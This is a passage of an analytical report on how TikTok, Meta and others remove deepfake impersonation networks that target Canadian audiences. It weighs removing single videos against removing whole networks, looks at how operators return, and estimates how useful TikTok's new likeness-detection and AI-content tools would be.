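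The researchers could answer part of this by checking the 293 account pages again, as they did on 11 November. But a missing page would not show who removed it, because operators sometimes delete their own accounts after being exposed.

### Removing a video and removing a network

A moderator or a program decides whether an individual video breaks a rule and should be removed. Fact-checkers can help with false claims, and TikTok pays AFP and more than a dozen other fact-checking organisations to verify videos. But a fact-checker could have established that Trump never issued a 48-hour ultimatum without noticing that the narrator's face was stolen.

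The platform can then use video fingerprints to look for copies, but these are less useful when the same story appears with a different face, voice and script.

To remove a network, a platform's investigators need evidence that the same people run the accounts. They can then remove all of them, including those whose videos would be acceptable on their own. It helps to remove them all at once, because if the accounts disappear a few at a time, the operators can work out how they were detected and change the rest.

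The ultimatum story shows how much the choice matters. The third row of this table is based on the assumption that the accounts that posted it had an average number of videos.

| What the platforms remove | Videos removed | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|
| One ultimatum video | 1 | 293 |
| Every ultimatum video | 161 | 293 |
| Every account that posted the story | About 1,400 | 164 |
| The whole network | 3,201 | 0 |

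The 161 ultimatum videos had 23% of the network's plays, so removing them all would have been worthwhile. But the operators were publishing about 100 videos a day and would have replaced them in less than two days.

Mistakes also do more harm when a platform removes whole accounts instead of single videos, because an innocent person can lose years of posts and all their followers. Someone who copied a caption, including its typo, could look like part of the operation. Platforms therefore have good reason to want more than matching captions before they act, though they can usually check their own records faster than an outsider could gather equivalent evidence.

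### Slower removals

Other impersonator accounts have stayed online much longer after someone reported them. The TikTok account that impersonated Mohammad Saleem, the American immigration lawyer, was still active 20 months after he began reporting it. Rabiyah told Saleem's story in October 2026 for Documented, a New York news site that covers immigrants.

Saleem's complaint should have been easier to judge than the Canadian network because it concerned one account, he could prove who he was, and the impostors were taking people's money. But he was one user filing reports, while the researchers had a list of 293 accounts and national news coverage. The contrast suggests that publicity affects how quickly a platform responds more than the harm involved does. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and journalists are more likely to write about a complaint that a platform ignored than one it resolved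 quickly.

During the 2025 federal election, Lavigne and colleagues followed a set of Facebook pages that advertised fake news stories and deepfakes to Canadians. Meta had taken down 41% of the pages they had identified by the morning of 24 April, four days before the vote, and 55% by the end of that day.

Meta removed about a quarter of the remaining pages in a day. At that rate, about 15% would still have been online on election day, plus any new ones. This is a poor result for advertising, because Meta reviews ads before they run and has payment details for them that it lacks for ordinary posts.

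Several of the websites that the pages advertised showed fake news only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses, which made Meta's job harder. Anyone who connected from elsewhere, including the United States, France and Hong Kong, saw something harmless, so a moderator who checked a link from abroad might have found nothing wrong. By contrast, anyone could watch the videos on the TikTok and Instagram accounts.

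### Copies, retellings and new accounts

Even if TikTok removed every video, copies on other platforms would stay up. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, followed 73 TikTok accounts that attacked the British government. In 2025, 39 of them posted videos about a nationwide curfew that the government had never announced. One video showed a fake Keir Starmer, then prime minister, threatening people with fines or arrest. It got 430,000 views on TikTok, and the claim then spread to X and Facebook. The most-viewed version NewsGuard mentions was an X post with 760,000 views, which would have stayed up even if TikTok had deleted all 73 accounts.

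A false story can also keep spreading after the original video is removed. The Mark Carney deepfake about car regulations used real footage from his 27 March 2025 address on American tariffs, and DFRLab found that it began spreading rapidly the day before the election. TikTok influencers kept repeating its claims after it was taken down. An influencer who sincerely describes an invented regulation has not posted a deepfake or joined a network, so a platform can't remove the post on either ground. It would have to judge the claim itself, which takes longer and is more contentious.

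The ultimatum story could outlast the network in the same way, because any real creator who believed it and posted about it would have done so on an account unconnected to the 293.

The operators could also start again, since they would still have the scripts, the software and the stolen clips after the accounts were removed. They brought 293 accounts into use in 90 days. At that pace they could replace the 157 that were active at the end in about seven weeks, and probably faster now that they know how.

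The network had few followers and relied on TikTok's feed to reach viewers, so deletion left the operators with little audience to rebuild. On an older social network, they would have lost an audience that had taken years to build. Their main new expense would be replacement accounts, especially if TikTok blocked the phones and phone numbers they had used before.

Operators did come back in the 2025 Facebook case. Lavigne and colleagues found that content Meta removed often reappeared in a similar form, including slightly altered Carney deepfakes. The Logic reported that Facebook seemed to be taking down some of the scam accounts while new ones kept appearing. Many used similar AI-generated photographs of smiling faces, or names such as "Red Leaf Report" and "Info Canada Now". The scams made money, so those operators had a strong reason to return. If the TikTok and Instagram network was only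 a test, its operators may already have learned what they wanted.

Spamouflage has been even harder to get rid of. Meta has acted against it since 2019 and removed thousands of its accounts, but the operation still targeted Chinese-language commentators in Canada in a campaign that the Canadian government disclosed in March 2025. The removals may still limit how many people the operation reaches, because it has to keep replacing its accounts, but that effect is hard to measure.

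The captions, typos and looping clips that exposed the Canadian network are a starting point for finding any successors, but its operators can also read about these clues in *Stolen Faces*, which is public. They could fix the typos in minutes, while changing when they work or finding new footage for every script would be harder.

### A tool for finding stolen faces

On 20 November, TikTok announced the global launch of a likeness detection tool. AFP reports that politicians and accounts with large TikTok followings can use it to find and report AI-generated content that shows them without their consent. TikTok presented it as protection for next year's elections in Italy, France, Greece and other European countries. The launch came a week after the removals in Canada, but there is no sign that the Canadian network prompted it.

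*TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) explains that people first verify their identity through a certified outside service, and those who are eligible can then receive notifications. The identity check is important because stalkers could use a tool that searched for any face on request.

A system like this presumably uses face recognition. Software turns a reference picture of the person into numbers that describe the face, does the same for faces in uploaded videos, and looks for close matches. Lip-sync deepfakes should be easy to find this way. The eyes, brow and hair in Raven's reel came from real footage of Ashley Hetherington, so the reel should match her about as well as her own videos do.

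Matching faces would also bring up fan clips, interviews and ordinary reposts. The person shown can tell these from deepfakes quickly, and far more reliably than software could. Hetherington, for example, knows she never made a video about Alberta's referendum.

The tool's value in a case like this depends on whether it shows people every video that contains their face or only those that TikTok's software flags as possibly AI-generated. If it shows only flagged videos, and the software detects AI-generated content no better than TikTok's labeling did, it would fail to show people most of the network's videos that use their faces. TikTok describes the tool as a way to find AI-generated content, which suggests some filtering, but the filter could be much looser than the one it uses for labels.

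TikTok's tool would not have found the two best-documented examples, Raven's reel and the six reels of Andrei Jikh, because it searches only TikTok and they were on Instagram. YouTube has a similar tool for its own site. A creator who wanted to monitor every major platform would have to enrol with each company that offered a tool, and give each company or its contractor proof of identity and probably a picture of their face.

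Many of the creators might not qualify either. Kitson says the tool is for public figures, particularly politicians and government officials, and it is unclear how many followers anyone else needs. Only TikTok followers count, so a creator who is well known on YouTube or Instagram could fall short. Cole Bennett, with hundreds of thousands of followers overall, has a better chance than most. The smallest creators have the least chance, even though fakes of them may be the most convincing to people who have never seen the real person.

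The tool could still be useful if only some creators had it. If 50 of the 226 people whose faces the network reportedly used had enrolled and reported every fake of themselves, at no more than about 14 videos each, their reports would have covered around 700 videos, or 22% of the total. If those videos were spread randomly across accounts, an account with 11 videos would have had a better than 90% chance of being reported at least once.

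The operators sometimes used one face repeatedly on the same account, so the reports would have covered fewer accounts than that. But even a few dozen accounts would have given TikTok's investigators plenty to start from. Reporting works only if TikTok investigates the account behind each reported video. If it just deletes the video, the operators lose a fifth of their output but can keep operating.

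### The AI-content checker

In November, TikTok also announced a tool for detecting AI-generated videos, Phelippeaux reported. Unlike the likeness tool, this kind of checker doesn't help people discover fakes, because someone has to come across a video and suspect it before using the tool. Few of the network's viewers seem to have become suspicious.

The checker's usefulness also depends on which signals it uses. If it relied on the same ones as TikTok's labels and performed no better, it would miss 24 out of 25 stolen-face videos from the network. A viewer who had rightly doubted one of those videos might then decide it was real.
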